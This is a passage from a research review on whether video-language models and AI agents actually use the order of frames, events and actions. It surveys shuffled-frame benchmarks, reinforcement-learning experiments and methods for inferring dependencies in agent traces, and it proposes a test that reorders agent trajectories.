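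Feng and colleagues then used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort the questions in seven benchmarks. They counted a question as answerable from text if both models answered it correctly without the video, and as answerable from the frames in any order if both were right with the original frames and after each of two shuffles. They counted it as temporal if at least one model was right with the original frames but failed after shuffling. Only 9% to 23% of the questions in each benchmark were temporal.

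These shares are rough estimates. A model that makes a new random guess among four options each time would be right on the original and wrong after both shuffles 14% of the time, so some questions classed as temporal may reflect lucky guesses. Between 19% and 47% of the questions fitted none of the three groups, and some of these may require order but have been too hard for both models.

A small effect of shuffling can also come from the model or the choice of frames. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026) reports that frame order made little difference to how well models recognised emotions in videos. Some facial expressions last only a quarter to half a second, so a sparse sample of frames can miss them, and the order of the sampled frames can't restore the missing information.

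### Video benchmarks built to need order

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of paired short videos that show the same people, objects and background but differ in what happens over time. For example, someone shakes a cup in one video and holds it still in the other. Each pair comes with two questions whose correct answers differ between the videos. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos, which random answers would achieve 6.3% of the time.

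GPT-5 got 46.3% of the 600 video pairs right with frames in order and 3.0% with frames shuffled. Its accuracy on single answers fell from 77.3% to 49.6%, about what guessing would give. The pair score can fall below chance because a model that can't tell two videos apart will often give the same answer for both, and one of those answers must be wrong.

The drop shows that GPT-5 needed the order of the frames to do well, but other models might not. Some pairs differ in how long an action lasts or how far something moves, and a bag of frames can reveal these differences. A model trained on shuffled frames might use them even though GPT-5 did not.

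With the frames in order, Gemini 3 Pro had the best model score in the benchmark's main test, at 48.2%, while people scored 98.2%. Giving Gemini five frames per second instead of one raised its score to 56.2%, but ten frames per second lowered it to 49.7%. The models tested date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

### When the correct answer moves with the events

In most of these tests, the answer stays the same after the shuffle. It changes in *What Happens When* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which rearranges whole events and asks models to list them in the order shown. One video shows someone laying stones in a circle, lighting pine needles and then looking at the ashes. If the first and last events trade places, the correct list starts with the ashes.

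On two collections of instructional videos, three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave the exact order of events for 25% to 41% of the original videos, but for less than 3% of the rearranged ones. Ahn and colleagues found that when a model was right on the original video and wrong on the rearranged one, it gave the same list for both in 78% to 93% of cases. In those cases, the model apparently relied on the usual order of events rather than the order shown.

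Here a large order gap is evidence that a model does *not* use the order it sees, because an order-blind model with good general knowledge would do well on ordinary videos and fail on rearranged ones. Interpreting the gap therefore requires knowing how rearrangement affects the correct answer.

To remove this shortcut, Ahn and colleagues joined clips of unrelated actions, such as swimming and eating spaghetti, in an arbitrary order, so that no sequence was more plausible than another. GPT-4o listed all the events correctly in 80% of videos with four events and 52% of those with eight. People scored 85% and 80%, and the best of eight existing open models scored 23% and 0.3%.

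GPT-4o can thus clearly use the order of events in a video, although shuffling hardly changed its scores on the benchmarks that Feng and colleagues tested. The small change in scores reflects the benchmarks more than the model. GPT-4o's failures on rearranged instructional videos also seem to come from relying more on a familiar scenario than on the order of events, which it can track when nothing else helps.

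### What rewards for correct answers teach about time

Developers can train video models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. Sadhu and Cooper tested whether this training makes models use the order of frames. They trained four open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on questions about simulated collisions, on self-made tasks such as restoring the order of shuffled frames, or on a mix of both.

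Most of the trained and untrained models showed no clear advantage from ordered frames. Of the 41 order gaps, 38 had a 95% interval that included zero. About two of the 41 intervals would exclude zero by chance even if order never mattered, so the three that did are weak evidence that order matters. But the intervals were too wide to rule out moderate effects.

The main exception was Qwen3-VL-4B. After training on the collision questions, it answered 35.2% correctly with ordered frames and 22.9% with shuffled ones. Before training, it scored 16.2% and 20.0%, both below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that the untrained model often failed to give a usable answer, so some of the change may come from better-formed answers. Training the same model on the self-made tasks raised its score to 50.5% with ordered frames and 49.5% with shuffled ones, so practice in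 restoring order evidently didn't make the model depend on order in these questions.

The 8-billion-parameter version improved by 4.8 points with ordered frames and by 10.5 points with no frames. At least part of what it learned must have been about the questions or the answer format. After training on simulated collisions alone, its accuracy on questions about the timing of events in real videos also fell from 70.7% to 44.0%. Adding real-video questions to the training data prevented almost all of this loss.

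A reward for correct answers can't teach a model to use order if the model can get the same reward without using order. Sadhu and Cooper suggest rewarding models on examples whose correct answer changes when the events are reordered, provided both orders are plausible. They didn't test this.

### What is known about agent trajectories

An agent that keeps records of past tasks needs to find those that resemble a new one. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (Krishnan, 2025) tests this kind of retrieval with text-based household tasks, such as cleaning an apple and putting it in a cabinet. It uses a small language model to convert each trajectory into a vector by averaging over its tokens, then ranks the trajectories by cosine similarity to the new task.

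Krishnan argues that averaging removes almost all information about order from such vectors, so "take the apple, then heat it" and "heat the apple, then take it" would be hard to tell apart. But an average is sure to ignore order only if each token has a fixed vector. Krishnan acknowledges that transformers also encode positions but says averaging weakens this signal.

None of the experiments reordered a trajectory, so they are only weak evidence that the vectors ignore order. They are good evidence that the vectors depend heavily on the names of objects, because search got worse when the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects. With vectors of the action lists, the ranking score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.756 to 0.488. With vectors of summaries that GPT-5 had written without naming specific objects, it fell only from 0.754 to 0.671. Both methods used the same averaging model, so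 averaging alone can't explain the larger drop.

A direct test would reverse two actions and check whether the vector moves further than it does after a rewording that keeps the meaning. It should also check whether the reversal changes which trajectories the search returns.

Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, recorded people doing office work on a computer and asked models to put three shuffled screenshots from the same recording in order. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, got 65.1% of these exactly right, compared with 16.7% for choosing one of the six orders at random. The models also had to consider that a screenshot might come from another recording, which makes guessing harder. Two open models often repeated the order in which they received the screenshots, which accounted for 38% to 46% of their errors.

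This shows that models can partly reconstruct the order of events on a desktop, so they may also repair a shuffled trajectory when they read it. But recovering order on request is different from using it in another task, and the recordings came from people rather than agents. Neither Krishnan nor Pillai and colleagues measured how reordering a language-model agent's trajectory changes another model's judgement of it. Event logs and video can't settle that question, because they contain different kinds of dependencies and the models had different tasks.

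### Dependencies between actions

To reorder a trajectory and keep it valid, researchers have to know which actions depend on which. These dependencies form a partial order, which fixes the order of some pairs of actions and leaves the order of others open. Any sequence that satisfies all the dependencies is a valid ordering.

*De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring a partial order from several successful trajectories of the same task. In one example, an agent sets up cloud servers. It first creates a private network. It can then create a subnet and a security group in either order, but it has to create the security group before adding access rules to it. It can start the servers only when the subnet and the rules are ready. Only three of the 120 possible orders of these five actions are valid.

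The method assumes that an agent usually picks its next action from those whose prerequisites are complete. Let F be this set of available actions, R the set of all remaining actions, and S(a) the number of remaining actions that depend directly or indirectly on action a. The probability of choosing an available action a is

p(a) = (1 − ε) · (1 + S(a))^β / Σ_{b∈F} (1 + S(b))^β + ε/|R|

β controls how strongly the agent prefers actions that many others depend on. A small ε allows for occasional dependency violations, such as when a log records events late. Once the network exists, one remaining action depends on the subnet and two depend on the security group. With β = 1 and ε = 0, the agent creates the subnet next with probability 2/5 and the security group with probability 3/5.

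The program searches for partial orders under which the observed trajectories are probable. It needs varied trajectories, because if every agent creates the subnet before the security group, we can't tell from the data whether the reverse would also work. In six cloud tasks, Li and colleagues measured the share of independent action pairs that occurred in both orders. The F1 score for recovering the true dependencies was 0.41 when this share was 80% and 0.87 when it was 90%.

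Li and colleagues wanted to make agents cheaper to run, so they didn't test whether models react to reordered trajectories. Their method could still help construct such tests. For that purpose, a missed dependency is worse than a false one, because it can make an impossible order look valid, while a false dependency only excludes some valid orders.

### A proposed test with valid and invalid orders

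A programming agent might take six actions: read file A, edit file A, read file B, edit file B, run tests, and commit the changes to the project's history. The agent has to read each file before editing it, finish both edits before running the tests, and run the tests before committing. The last two actions have fixed places. The four file actions have 4! = 24 orders, but each read must come before its edit, which leaves 24/(2 × 2) = 6. Only six of the 720 possible orders of all six actions respect the dependencies, so a random shuffle breaks at least one dependency more than 99% of the time.

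This test is a proposal, not an established method. Researchers would give a model the original trajectory, several valid reorderings and several invalid ones, and compare its outputs. As suggested earlier for reasoning traces, the valid and invalid reorderings should move actions about equally far. For example, each could swap just one pair of neighbouring actions. Swapping "edit A" with "read B" is valid, but swapping "read A" with "edit A" is not, because the agent would have to change text it hadn't yet seen.

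If x is the original trajectory, V is the set of valid reorderings and I is the matched set of invalid ones, the effect of breaking dependencies is

E = (1/|I|) Σ_{x′∈I} JS(x, x′) − (1/|V|) Σ_{x′∈V} JS(x, x′)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's output distributions for the two trajectories. A clearly positive E would mean that the model reacts more to broken dependencies than to a harmless change of order. If both averages are large and similar, the model is sensitive to order but doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. If both are close to zero, the model may ignore order, or it may have worked out the original sequence.

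A positive E could still be a reaction to an impossible record, so the evaluation should include orders that break a requirement but could really happen. For example, if the agent runs the tests after editing A but before editing B, the final files are the same, but the tests no longer cover the whole commit. The question for the model could be whether the agent tested every change before committing, and the answer is yes for the original and no for the altered version. If there are equal numbers of both versions and they contain the same actions and results, a model that uses only the bag of events can't score above 50%.

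To keep the contents identical, researchers should move each result with its action, then replay the new order to check that every result stays the same. In the last example, the tests would have to pass both before and after the edit to B. There may also be hidden dependencies, such as when editing A automatically changes B and so changes the result of reading B. Timestamps and agent remarks such as "A is fixed, so now I'll look at B" can reveal the original order. Removing them from every version, including the original, makes the comparison fairer but the trajectories less natural.

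When an agent tracks down a bug, each step may depend on the result of the previous one, so the steps can't be validly reordered. A test that relies on reordering would therefore contain mostly tasks with independent parts, and its results might not apply to long chains of dependent actions, where order matters most.
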